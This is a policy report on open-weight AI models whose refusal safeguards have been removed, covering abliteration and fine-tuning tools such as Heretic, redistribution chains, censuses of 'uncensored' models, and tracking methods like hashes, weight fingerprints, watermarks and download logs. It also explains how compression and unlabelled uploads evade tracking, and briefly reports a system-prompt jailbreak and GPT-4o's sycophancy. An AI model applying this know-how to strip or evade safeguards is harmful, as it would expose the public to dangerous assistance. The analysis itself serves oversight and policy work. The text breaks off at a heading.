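# Government monitoring of open-weight AI models whose safeguards have been removed

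## Open-weight models and the removal of their safeguards

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model. Weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how a model responds, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all publish open-weight models. A hospital can run one without sending patient data to an outside company, and a developer can adapt one to a language its maker neglected. People can also remove the training that makes such a model refuse dangerous requests, then share the altered copy. In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of these copies, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report. How well a government can track these copies or their users depends first on how the models work and how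 they spread.

Users can reach a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through the servers of its developer or a partner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, so the two kinds differ more in who controls them than in what they can do.

### What a download contains

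A large language model computes its answer from the user's text and billions of numerical values called weights. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explained in a report under Executive Order 14110 of 2023 that the model learns these values from many examples, known as training data. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer "open-weight" to the common but looser term "open source" because most releases include neither the training data nor the training pipeline.

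A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, where it picks up most of its knowledge, including knowledge of dangerous subjects. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The developer then trains it to behave as intended. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer adjusts the weights towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the weights directly from the record of which answers people preferred, without a second model. If people consistently prefer refusals over instructions for making explosives, the model learns to refuse requests for those instructions.

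This kind of refusal is stored entirely in the model's weights, as is the knowledge it withholds, so anyone who downloads the weights gets both. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers find it hard to delete what a model has already learned. Refusal training mostly keeps that knowledge out of the model's answers, so anyone who undoes the training can recover the knowledge without having to teach it to the model.

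Developers of closed models supplement refusals with filters that screen what users type and what the model returns, identity checks on customers, and systems that look for patterns of abuse. These safeguards are separate programs and procedures on the developer's servers, so a person who downloads a model's weights does not get them. A developer can publish a filter alongside an open-weight model, but Casper and colleagues consider such filters valuable for users who want them and trivial for anyone else to disable. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, tells businesses that they may need to build extra safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's hosted products.

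### What a developer can do after misuse

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a system that the company oversees. Anthropic relied on the server to see the use, connect it with an account and cut the account off.

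A closed developer can also change the model itself. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models, which had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could not recall it in the same way. On the day of its release, the company acknowledged that if attackers retrain the model to cause harm, OpenAI can neither add protections to their copies nor revoke access.

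An open-weight developer has a few weaker means of control. It can publish a corrected version, though Tse and colleagues note that the correction works only where people choose to adopt it. It can delete the official download page, but anyone who already has the file can share it by other means. NTIA cites Mistral AI's release of its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. The developer can also attach a licence that forbids harmful uses. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied applications that ran on models without refusals and found that at least a quarter of the open models behind them were being used in breach of their licences. Where an open-weight developer runs its own chat service, as DeepSeek and Mistral do, it can keep logs and ban accounts there like any closed developer, but those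 logs don't cover people who run downloaded copies.

Closed models are also vulnerable. Users can get around their refusals with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaking, and NPR reported that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence. But the developer of a closed model may notice the misuse, and a fix on its servers reaches every user at once.

### How people remove refusals

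People remove safeguards from open-weight models in three main ways. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case chosen to teach it to comply. Abliteration edits the weights directly to suppress the model's tendency to refuse. Merging blends the weights of a model that no longer refuses with those of another model, usually to gain an ability the first one lacks.

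Removing safeguards was cheap even before the process was automated. Sokhansanj cites a team that used 2024 technology to strip most of the protections from a model with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights) for under $200. He also reports that such changes did not substantially reduce general performance in the studies he reviewed. Researchers are working on safeguards that would survive release, but Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any of them, so the realistic aim is to make them harder to remove.

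Until November 2025, abliteration required a working knowledge of the internals of language models, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of altered models on public sites. Then a programmer named Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free tool that automates the process. In May 2026 the Financial Times used Heretic to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions on subjects that the original had declined to discuss. Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The Irish Times reprinted the report as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

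The journalist's trial covered only one model, and the article gives no refusal rates from before and after, so it doesn't measure how well the alteration worked. It does show that automation has removed the need for expertise, at least for models of this size. The largest open-weight models need costly servers even to run, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from frontier models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. But this barrier restricts people who alter models more than people who use them, because one well-equipped group can alter a large model once and make it available to everyone else. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reported that in September 2026 a company called Abliteration.ai was already offering an altered version of GLM-5.3, a large model from Z.AI, through an ordinary web browser, so its customers need no technical skill and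 no servers of their own.

### What counts as a de-restricted model

A de-restricted model is a copy of an open-weight model whose weights someone has changed in order to remove its safeguards, meaning its refusals to help with harm. The copy meets this definition only if the change worked, whether or not the person who made it wanted to do harm. People share and sell such copies as "uncensored".

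Researchers define uncensored models differently. 10a Labs uses a definition close to the one used here, which covers techniques that intentionally remove refusals from the weights and leaves out external filters. Lin and colleagues include any model that lacks proper filtering and ethical safeguards and can therefore produce harmful content, whether or not anyone altered it. *Malla* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, called a model uncensored if it could generate any content without filtering, and so included Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, two of OpenAI's closed models.

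| Case | Weights altered? | Aim of removing safeguards? | Answers harmful requests? | De-restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model that never had refusals | No | No | Yes | No |
| Chinese model altered only to discuss censored politics | Yes | No | No, if its other refusals survive | No |
| Model tuned for adult fiction | Yes | Depends on the maker | Only a test can tell | Sometimes |
| Security researcher's test copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
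| Intact model under a permissive instruction | No | Yes, but through the instruction | Yes | No |

Some models labelled uncensored never had safeguards to remove. Lin and colleagues apply the label to 11,598 models, including the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had no moderation mechanism when Mistral published it. The label fits if the test is how a model behaves. But Lin and colleagues report more than 19 million downloads of Mistral-7B-v0.1, and a government would be wrong to read that figure as the audience for models whose safeguards had been removed. A similar difficulty arises when someone fine-tunes a base model on conversations that contain no refusals. Lin and colleagues give the example of Nous-Capybara-7B-V1.9, whose makers did not add refusals to a model that had none.

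For a Chinese model, it can be hard to decide which refusals matter. Suppose a developer trains a model to avoid certain political subjects, and a user abroad retrains it to discuss them while it continues to refuse requests about weapons. The model could fairly be called "uncensored" because the user deliberately removed a restriction, but that restriction did not protect anyone from harm in the ordinary sense. Authorities in Beijing may disagree, and a statute that bans the removal of "developer restrictions" without saying which ones would put the government that passed it in the position of enforcing another state's censorship.

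Whether a model tuned for adult fiction counts as having had its safeguards removed depends on both its maker's intent and its behaviour. 10a Labs describes one model built specifically for explicit content, and Sokhansanj used "roleplay" as a search term when collecting altered models, so a survey of this kind can include models whose makers only wanted livelier fiction. Tse and colleagues point to evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. A model tuned for romance may still refuse to help with a poison, or may have lost that refusal without its maker noticing, and only testing its answers can show which. An accidental loss falls outside the definition, even though the danger to the public may be the same.

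OpenAI supplied the clearest example of a researcher's copy. Before releasing gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) explains the reason: testing only the released version misses what determined attackers will do with it. The copy was de-restricted in every respect, but OpenAI made it to estimate the worst case. Because the weights don't reveal why a model was altered, a law meant to spare such work has to be based on publication or use, or give researchers an explicit exemption.

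The last case did not involve changing the model's weights. In 2026 the security company Mindgard got Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous material by interfering with its system instructions, the standing text that governs how a model responds to prompts. Sokhansanj distinguishes this sort of jailbreaking from permanent changes to the weights. The distinction matters for monitoring because an inspector could find evidence of the jailbreak in the instructions and the model's answers, but not by comparing Mindgard's model file with the official one.

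A law or a count of altered models needs to choose among these tests because each requires different evidence. A change in the weights is the easiest to establish, by comparison with the original, but every harmless adaptation changes the weights too. Intent suits a criminal offence, and researchers can often infer it from a model's name or description, but a maker who expects scrutiny can write a less revealing description. Behaviour is closest to what the public cares about but takes the most work to check. Lin and colleagues estimated that Hugging Face, the largest public site for language models, held 700,000 of them in June 2024 and that each would take ten minutes or more to install. Installing them all on a single machine would take at least thirteen years, not including any testing. If such a site had to remove altered models, it would in practice rely on names and descriptions and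 test only the doubtful cases.

### From developer to user

Most altered models pass through several people or companies, and 10a Labs traced nearly every step for one of them. The French company Mistral developed and published the original, an open-weight model called Mistral-Small-24B. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned the creator of Dolphin, a well-known family of uncensored models, to make a version that would not refuse requests. The Dolphin creator is the producer here, meaning the person or group that removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result. By Venice's own account, the new model refused only 2.2% of requests.

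Redistributors, including the accounts mradermacher and bartowski, then made 73 further versions of the Venice model. They needed no arrangement with the model's producer because the original was public. Redistributors are people or groups who repackage models that others have altered, and most never remove safeguards themselves. They usually publish compressed copies, which store each weight at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Hugging Face (2026), describing models in general, says that such intermediaries now influence a meaningful part of what typical users can run.

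Both groups upload their work to a repository, a site that hosts models for download. (The word also means a single model's page on such a site.) The main one is Hugging Face, which hosts the 73 versions. Repackaging can unintentionally weaken a control. Some developers ask people to log in before downloading a model, but a third party who uploads a copy doesn't have to, and Sokhansanj observes that users can avoid having their downloads tracked this way.

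Developers take the model from the repository and build it into applications. 10a Labs found 77 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that used either the Venice model or Venice's paid service. They included chatbots, coding assistants, security tools and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot known for being sold to criminals. Developers give a model a particular purpose by adding instructions and connecting it to other software, and this is often the step that makes an application malicious, with no further change to the weights.

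The user at the end of the chain may know nothing about the earlier stages. Some people reach altered models through bots on the messaging service Telegram, where the model appears as a contact that replies to messages. Others download a compressed copy and run it on a laptop, offline if they like, so their prompts don't pass through any company's servers. Others pay Venice, an inference provider, which is a company that runs models on its own machines for paying users. Venice charges 20 cents per million tokens (the word fragments used for billing) for a model from the same uncensored line that hobbyists can download for free. Its servers have to process every prompt those customers send.

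## Tracking copies of modified models

People who remove a model's safeguards and want others to use it usually put "uncensored" or "abliterated" in its name and upload it to Hugging Face, where anyone can find it with a search. Several groups have counted altered models this way. Their totals range from about 6,000 to more than 29,000, mostly because they counted different things. Unlabelled copies are harder to track because someone has to recognise them from the file itself or from the model's answers.

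### The 10a Labs census

10a Labs produced the most detailed count, which covers repositories published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It searched for 43 terms that strongly suggest removed safeguards and 12 that do so only in some contexts, including Chinese and Japanese equivalents. It also went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. The search returned 17,727 candidates. GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, classified each one as an original altered model, a compressed copy, a merge, a malicious dataset or a false positive. It rejected 30.3%. The remaining 12,360 repositories included 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets.

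These are counts of repositories, and several repositories can hold the same weights. The 3,471 originals are the better starting point for estimating how many distinct altered models exist. The larger total is more useful for estimating how many places offer one for download.

Output rose sharply towards the end of the period. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Weidmann released Heretic, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. Heretic accounted for 55.5% of new originals in November 2025, its first month, and for 54% in early 2026. If its share was similar throughout, producers using other methods were still publishing roughly 150 a month, well above the old rate, so the tool may not explain the whole increase. But there is no indication of how 21% of the originals were altered, and some of those could have been made with Heretic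 too. The counts for the early months may also be too low, because a search finds only repositories that still exist.

Many people make altered models, but few repackage them on a large scale. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors. Of the producers, 61% had published a single model and only 24% also redistributed models. Three accounts published 52% of all the compressed copies: mradermacher with 2,905, Triangle104 with 936 and RichardErkhov with 364. RichardErkhov claims to belong to "Team mradermacher", so the three accounts may be only two operations. Mradermacher has had about 3,000 discussions with users and takes requests from the public, so its output depends partly on what people ask for. 10a Labs saw no sign that it coordinates with the producers whose models it compresses.

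10a Labs also searched GitHub for software that uses these models. It started with 44,705 candidate projects and kept 1,643 that have an uncensored model built in, use one by default or recommend one. It classed 411 of them, a quarter, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 1,232 could serve legitimate or harmful ends. General chatbots made up 37% of the total, while security tools and document-processing software made up 16% each.

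New projects of this kind rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before Heretic existed, and 10a Labs instead links it to Ollama, a program that lets users install a model from its own library with one command. The instructions for 43% of the projects mention Ollama, compared with 14% that mention a direct download from Hugging Face. The Dolphin family, which is in Ollama's library, powers 30% of the projects. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. It is also impossible to tell from a project's code whether anyone runs it.

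The census has some large gaps. It counts models only on Hugging Face, so it misses those on ModelScope (a Chinese repository), in private repositories, and in files that people host themselves or pass on directly. This omission matters because Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per query, and 10a Labs believes this limit caused it to miss many projects in languages other than English.

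No person checked GPT-5's sorting against a labelled sample. For its census, 10a Labs did not measure precision, the share of the models GPT-5 kept that belonged there, or recall, the share of all the relevant models that it found. Lin and colleagues offer a rough comparison. They gave an older model, Llama 3.3, descriptions of models whose status they had already established and asked whether each was uncensored. It misjudged about one in seven. GPT-5's error rate could be much lower, since it is more capable and had a different task.

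### Why other counts differ

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* counted 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts up to 9 September 2025. Sokhansanj searched for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered", but also for "roleplay" and "unlock". He filtered out other kinds of software, such as image generators, but kept doubtful cases. Some of the repositories may therefore contain models with intact safeguards.

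Unlike 10a Labs, Sokhansanj tested a sample of the altered models. He gave 20 of them, and five intact models, 50 requests on subjects such as fraud, drugs and disinformation. The altered models complied, fully or in part, with 80.0% of the requests on average, against 19.2% for the intact models. (10a Labs quotes 74.1%, from the preprint of September 2025.) GPT-5 graded the answers, and its grades matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.3% of the 300 answers he checked. The results are good evidence that the labels on these 20 models were broadly accurate. They don't give an error rate for the other repositories, because he chose the 20 to represent the main model families and favoured large, recent models within each.

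Lin and colleagues counted more models, 11,598, with data that ended two months earlier. Their wider definition includes base models that never had safeguards, and they searched for the names of 41 mainstream model families as well as for words like "uncensored". The earliest models in their set date from March 2022, almost two years before the 10a Labs census begins.

WXXI News reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. The report drew on research by NCITE, a consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the US Department of Homeland Security supports. Abliteration is only one way to remove safeguards, so the total number of altered models should be higher.

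The largest total comes from Tech Against Terrorism (2026), a British non-profit that wants governments and companies to act where people distribute altered models. The group found more than 29,000 Hugging Face repositories in late September 2026 that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

| Count | Total | Latest data | What it includes |
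|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | 1 July 2025 | Models judged to lack safeguards, including base models |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 8,608 | 9 September 2025 | Text-model repositories that match a broad list of keywords |
| 10a Labs | 12,360, of which 3,471 originals | Early March 2026 | Originals, compressed copies, merges and datasets, after screening by GPT-5 |
| NCITE, in WXXI News | Over 6,000 | May 2026 | Abliterated models only |
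| Tech Against Terrorism, in CBS News | Over 29,000 | Late September 2026 | Repositories that advertise a model as uncensored or without safeguards |

Growth alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 12,360 and 29,000. Uploads of all kinds peaked at 1,077 a month in the 10a Labs data. If they had continued at that pace, the total would have reached about 19,500 by late September. Either uploads accelerated again or Tech Against Terrorism included repositories that 10a Labs would have rejected. If Tech Against Terrorism counted every repository that advertised itself this way, such repositories must account for some of the gap, since 10a Labs rejected nearly a third of the repositories its own keywords returned.

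A government that quotes the largest figure as the number of dangerous models would overstate what anyone has measured. All of these totals also go out of date quickly. Tech Against Terrorism told CBS News that abliterated versions of popular models appear less than three days after the originals.

Sokhansanj's data are a better guide to how many copies redistributors publish than to how many people use them. He recorded 43.1 million downloads for his set, but a user who starts a fresh cloud machine may download the same model again, and Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per person. He also reports that repositories marked as compressed attracted only 10.1% of tracked downloads, which would make redistributors look much less important than their number of copies suggests. Yet he credits mradermacher, which specialises in compressed copies, with 21.5%. The 10.1% figure may be too low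 because he inferred compression from labels and did not inspect the files.

### Names and declared parents

A model's name or description is the easiest evidence to collect, because a tracker can read it without downloading the model, but it works only if the uploader is candid. Lin and colleagues tested simple keyword matching on models of known status and found 82.6% precision and 74.2% recall. Some intact models carry warnings about unpredictable answers that make them look uncensored, and some altered models have almost no description.

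Many repository pages also name the model's parent, which is the model its maker started from, and the datasets used to train it further. Lin and colleagues used these declarations to find models that keyword searches miss. They built a graph that links each parent model or dataset to whatever someone made from it, and recorded whether the maker had trained, merged, compressed or copied it. They then labelled the models and datasets whose descriptions made their status clear, and trained a neural network to classify the rest. For each model, the neural network combines the model's own description with those of its neighbours in the graph, and it learns from the labelled examples how much weight to give each neighbour.

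One model in their data, ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, shows how this works. Its maker doesn't state on the model's page whether it has safeguards, but does state that it was trained on a dataset known to contain harmful content and that its parent model was uncensored. The network predicted that the model would comply with harmful requests, and in a test it complied 92.7% of the time.

On models of known status, this method reached about 98.9% for both precision and recall. Those scores probably overstate its accuracy, because the uncensored examples came from a directory of uncensored models and from pages tagged "uncensored", so their makers or promoters had already declared them. Lin and colleagues also ran 84 of the models the system had flagged and judged every one uncensored. That supports its precision but doesn't measure how many undeclared models it missed. It did miss OrpoLlama-3-8B-instruct-uncensored,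 despite its name; the model's page had neither a description nor a declared parent.

### File hashes

A tracker who has the file can compute its hash, a short string of characters derived from every byte in it. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters however large the file is. Identical files always have the same hash, and for practical purposes different files never do. A site with a list of banned files' hashes can therefore recognise an exact copy of any of them, even if the uploader has renamed it.

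In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deleted at least 50,000 models built to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that some users uploaded them again to Hugging Face under names like "Test model", which hid their purpose. Two researchers at the University of Zurich had a list of the deleted models that included each one's SHA-256 hash. Anyone with that list could recognise an unchanged file under its new name.

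Compression defeats hash matching. Suppose one weight in the original file is 0.0137. A redistributor who stores it in four bits has only 16 possible values to choose from and has to round it to the nearest, say 0.0125. The same happens to billions of other weights. The compressed model gives similar answers, but its file has a completely different hash. Compressing the same model with different settings produces a third hash.

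Abliteration and fine-tuning both change a model's weights, and changing even one weight gives the file a different hash. A list of hashes can therefore catch re-uploads of files that someone has already identified, but it can't connect an altered model to its original, so it is easy to evade.

### Comparing weights and behaviour

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so the modified model still resembles the original. Two large models trained separately from scratch end up with very different weights because training starts from random values. Someone tracking copies can therefore use the resemblance, often called a fingerprint, to establish which model a copy came from when the uploader has not declared it.

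The simplest test for whether one model is a modified copy of another compares their weights position by position and measures how similar they are. But someone can defeat this test by reordering a model's internal units, which moves the weights around in the file without changing the model's answers. Researchers therefore look for properties that reordering doesn't change.

*Who Built This Model?* (2026) examines the overall structure of a model's weights. A model stores its weights in large tables called matrices, and any matrix can be described by a set of main directions and how strongly it stretches its input along each one. These strengths, called singular values, stay the same when someone reorders the rows or columns. They also change little when the weights change little, because no singular value can shift by more than the maximum amount that the change, treated as a matrix itself,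 can stretch an input of length one. The paper combines singular values with a comparison of the directions to try to separate models of independent origin from models in the same series and from models that share a parent. This distinction matters because a developer's successive models may resemble each other without one being an altered copy of another.

Such comparisons need a reference copy of each likely parent. The 10a Labs data suggest that a tracker could begin with a few model families. Llama, Gemma and Mistral account for 84% of the repositories derived from identified Western models, and Alibaba's Qwen for 80% of those derived from identified Chinese ones. Together these four families cover roughly three-quarters of the census, although each contains many versions. *modelDNA* (2026) proposes to reduce the work further by comparing only a sample of the weights, and to identify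 the separate parents of a merged model.

Other methods run both models on the same text and compare what happens inside them. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested several fingerprints after fine-tuning, pruning (removing parts of a model to make it smaller), compression and merging. PCS and ICS, two fingerprints based directly on the weights, showed clearly lower similarity to the original for some fine-tuned models. TrFP, the paper's trajectory method, gave a similarity close to 1, the maximum, for every fine-tuned model and remained stable after pruning. Two other methods, REEF and CREF, still showed relatively high similarity after compression.

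These results make it plausible that a tracker could recognise most altered copies of a known model. The four changes did not include abliteration, however. Abliteration is a narrow edit, so it should disturb a fingerprint less than extensive fine-tuning does, but that is an inference from how it works. The test must also give low scores to unrelated models. Hugging Face hosted more than two million models of all kinds when Sokhansanj collected his data, so even a test that wrongly matched only one unrelated model in a thousand would raise about 2,000 false alarms.

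Harmless adaptations descend from the same parent models, so the tracker also has to test whether a matching model refuses harmful requests. But one of Sokhansanj's intact models, a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, complied with 39% of his harmful requests, so compliance alone doesn't prove that anyone removed a model's safeguards. To conclude that a copy's safeguards were removed, the tracker needs evidence that the copy descends from the parent and refuses clearly fewer harmful requests than the parent does.

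### Watermarks placed before release

A developer can also plant a mark in a model before publishing it. The usual approach is to train the model to give an unusual reply to a secret question. The developer can later put the question to a suspect model and look for the reply. This has an advantage over comparing weights, because it can work on a model that someone offers only through a website. (Watermark can also mean a hidden pattern in the text a model writes, which helps to identify the text and not the copy that wrote it.)

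*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its planted marks still worked after compression, which can alter or erase such marks. Most of its marks also survived further training on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of medical conversations. *EverTracer* (2025) compared several other marks after further fine-tuning and recorded some success rates of 0%, which means the check no longer recognised the model at all. In the tests for *CTCC* (2025), a rival method called ProFlingo withstood merging and fine-tuning better than pruning. A mark that resists one kind of change may therefore not survive another.

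The tests have become more demanding. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) compresses models to eight and four bits, prunes up to half of their weights and trains them further on four datasets. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) merges marked models with others in nine proportions and also changes a marked model's system instructions. Testing with different instructions matters for commercial services, whose operators normally add their own.

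But the training data in these experiments consist mostly of everyday instructions, mathematics and ordinary conversations, so the results show what happens when someone adapts a model for normal use. A producer who deliberately removes refusals uses different data or edits the weights directly, and may also try to remove the mark if they know about it. Many of these researchers want to help companies prove that a competitor stole a model. An investigator in such a case has one suspect and one owner, which is easier than searching a whole repository for unknown copies.

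Watermarks also can't help track copies of models that developers have already released without them. For example, a watermark in a future version of Llama wouldn't help identify copies of Llama 3.3.

| Method | What the tracker needs | If someone compresses or alters the model | What a match establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and description | The repository page | Works if the uploader keeps an honest label | What the uploader claims |
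| Declared parent | The repository page | Works if the uploader names the parent | Claimed descent |
| File hash | The file and a list of known hashes | Fails | An identical file |
| Comparison of weights | Both sets of weights | Can weaken after heavy fine-tuning | Probable descent |
| Comparison of internal behaviour | Both models, running | Best methods remained stable in published tests | Probable descent |
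| Planted watermark | A mark made before release, and a way to question the model | Varies by method and by type of change | Descent from the marked model |

### One producer and 1,800 copies

Tracking only the account that first published a modified model can miss most of its copies. 10a Labs found 192 originals by a producer called huihui-ai, which other people had turned into about 1,800 compressed copies. That is more than nine copies per original, compared with an average of 2.4 across the census. Those copies alone made up about 14% of all the repositories that 10a Labs identified.

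If Hugging Face deleted huihui-ai's account, the 192 originals would disappear from the site, but the 1,800 copies would stay online because they are separate repositories in other people's accounts. Each copy contains a full set of weights, so it runs without the original. Someone who wanted one of the models could search for its name and download a compressed copy.

Hugging Face could find many of these copies without advanced techniques. Redistributors want people to know what they are offering, so they often keep the producer's name in the title. Tensorblock, a conversion service, did so with at least one of huihui-ai's models. Others name the parent model on the repository page. The site could use these names to find each original's copies, and then any copies of those.

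The hashes of the 192 originals would be useless for finding the compressed copies, because compression has changed every file. Once the site had found the 1,800 copies, it could record their hashes to stop people from uploading the same files again. But anyone who had saved an original could get around the list by compressing it again.

10a Labs could not identify the base model for 777 of its 12,360 repositories, mainly because redistributors had repackaged models under custom names without declaring a parent. To trace these copies to their originals, the site would have to compare weights or behaviour. It could do nothing about copies in Ollama's library or on other platforms, and those platforms would need to run their own searches.

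Deleting a large redistributor's account would remove more copies in one step. After 10a Labs collected its data, Triangle104's account and models disappeared from Hugging Face, along with 936 compressed copies. 10a Labs says copies of those models still exist elsewhere, but doesn't give a number.

### Copies without a label

All five counts depend heavily on what people choose to publish about their models. Lin and colleagues could tell how 98% of the models they found had been made, which suggests that makers who publish are usually open about their methods. The high figure may also reflect how they searched, since a maker who discloses nothing is much less likely to turn up.

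A producer could upload an altered model to a public site under a neutral name and leave the description blank. The account, date and file would still be visible. If the uploader includes a configuration file, it normally shows the model's type, but fewer than half of the models that Lin and colleagues identified had one. A tracker could still compare the weights with those of the main model families and then test the model's answers. However, nothing on the page would draw attention to this model, so a tracker would struggle to know which of two million models to examine.

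If the producer makes the repository private, only the host and the people with access can see it. Hugging Face could in principle check the files for known hashes or fingerprints, but outside researchers could not. If the producer instead sends the model directly to someone or hands it over on a drive, there is no page to search. A tracker might obtain a copy from an informant or a seized computer, and could then establish where it came from. The methods described above are more useful for identifying a copy than for finding one.

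A copy that someone runs behind a public website is slightly easier to investigate, because an investigator can send it prompts. A watermark in its answers might reveal which model it was derived from, and the answers would show whether it refuses harmful requests. But the investigator would first need a reason to look at that website.

Some altered copies never circulate. A person can download an official model and run Heretic on it at home, and the only public trace is the download of the original, which looks the same as any other. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep Heretic available even if sites such as Hugging Face take down abliterated models. If he succeeds, people will still be able to make their own altered copies after such a takedown.

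## Detecting who runs a modified model offline

A government can find an altered model on a public site without learning anything about the people who use it. It may want to know whether the file exists, who downloaded it, who still has it, what users asked it, and what they did with the answers. Different people hold the evidence for each.

Suppose someone downloads an altered Llama model from Hugging Face on Monday and runs it on Tuesday with the computer offline. The model's page is public, so anyone can see that the file exists. During the download, Hugging Face receives the person's IP address, which identifies their internet connection, and can link the download to an account if the person has logged in. The internet provider knows which customer had that address, but encryption normally hides which file the customer downloaded. On Tuesday nothing leaves the computer, so neither company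 learns what the person asked the model, or even whether they opened the file.

In the United States, investigators can usually get a customer's name and connection records from a company with a subpoena, a demand that needs no judge's approval in advance. More detailed records generally require a court order. To read private files or search a computer, investigators normally need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to believe the search will find evidence of a crime.

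| What an authority wants to know | Trace | Who holds the trace | Usual legal route in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the file exists | A repository page | The host | None for a public page; a warrant for a private repository |
| Who downloaded it | An IP address, a time and perhaps an account | The host and the internet provider | Subpoena or court order |
| Who still has it | A file on a disk | The user | Warrant to search the device |
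| What they asked it | A chat history on the device, or a hosted service's logs | The user or the inference provider | Warrant |
| What they did with the answers | Messages, malware, purchases, materials | Victims, suppliers, banks, witnesses | A voluntary report, a subpoena or a warrant, depending on the record |

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also let intelligence agencies target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The agencies could compel US communications providers to cooperate. The section lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US civil-liberties group, expected the surveillance to continue anyway. Its *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against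 Extension* (2026) points out that the court overseeing the surveillance had already approved it through March 2027.

This power works only if a provider has data to hand over. An agency might use it to obtain a foreign customer's prompts from an American company that runs models. If the same customer runs a model on a disconnected laptop, no provider has the prompts, and the agency would have to get into the laptop.

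### Why download counts mislead

Hugging Face measures downloads by counting requests for files, not the people making them. Its *Models Download Stats* explains that its servers count every request for certain files in each repository, by default a small settings file. The count includes requests for only a file's details, so software that checks a model without downloading it can raise the total.

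Automated systems can greatly inflate download counts. If a company tests its chatbot 100 times a day, each time on a fresh cloud machine that requests the settings file, it adds 3,000 downloads in 30 days without adding any users. For the compressed format most common on home computers, Hugging Face counts every model file because each one works on its own, so copying a whole repository of ten compressed versions can add ten downloads.

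Hugging Face's download count can also be too low. If one person saves a model to a shared drive and 50 colleagues copy it, Hugging Face records one download. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, one publisher complained that the site was missing genuine downloads, including those made through its own software. *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* describes how another user stored the all-time totals of several popular models every day and found that some fell overnight, which a true running total can't do.

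One possible reason is that Hugging Face sometimes identifies downloads as spam and removes them later. *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, a post by yjernite of the company's Data for Research group, advises researchers to treat the counts as noisy because of these removals and other sources of error, including saved copies, cloud machines whose addresses change, and VPNs, which hide a user's address. The 43.1 million downloads that Sokhansanj recorded for altered models are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of users.

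The server logs behind the download counts are better evidence for an investigator. Hugging Face counts all the files of a dataset that one IP address fetches within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*, so its servers evidently process users' addresses. An address may still lead only to a household, a university or a VPN company. Organisations with paid accounts get less information. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a page that shows an organisation's administrators how much each member downloaded and the date of the last download, but not which files, so an employer could not tell from it whether someone had downloaded a modified model.

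### What a seized computer shows

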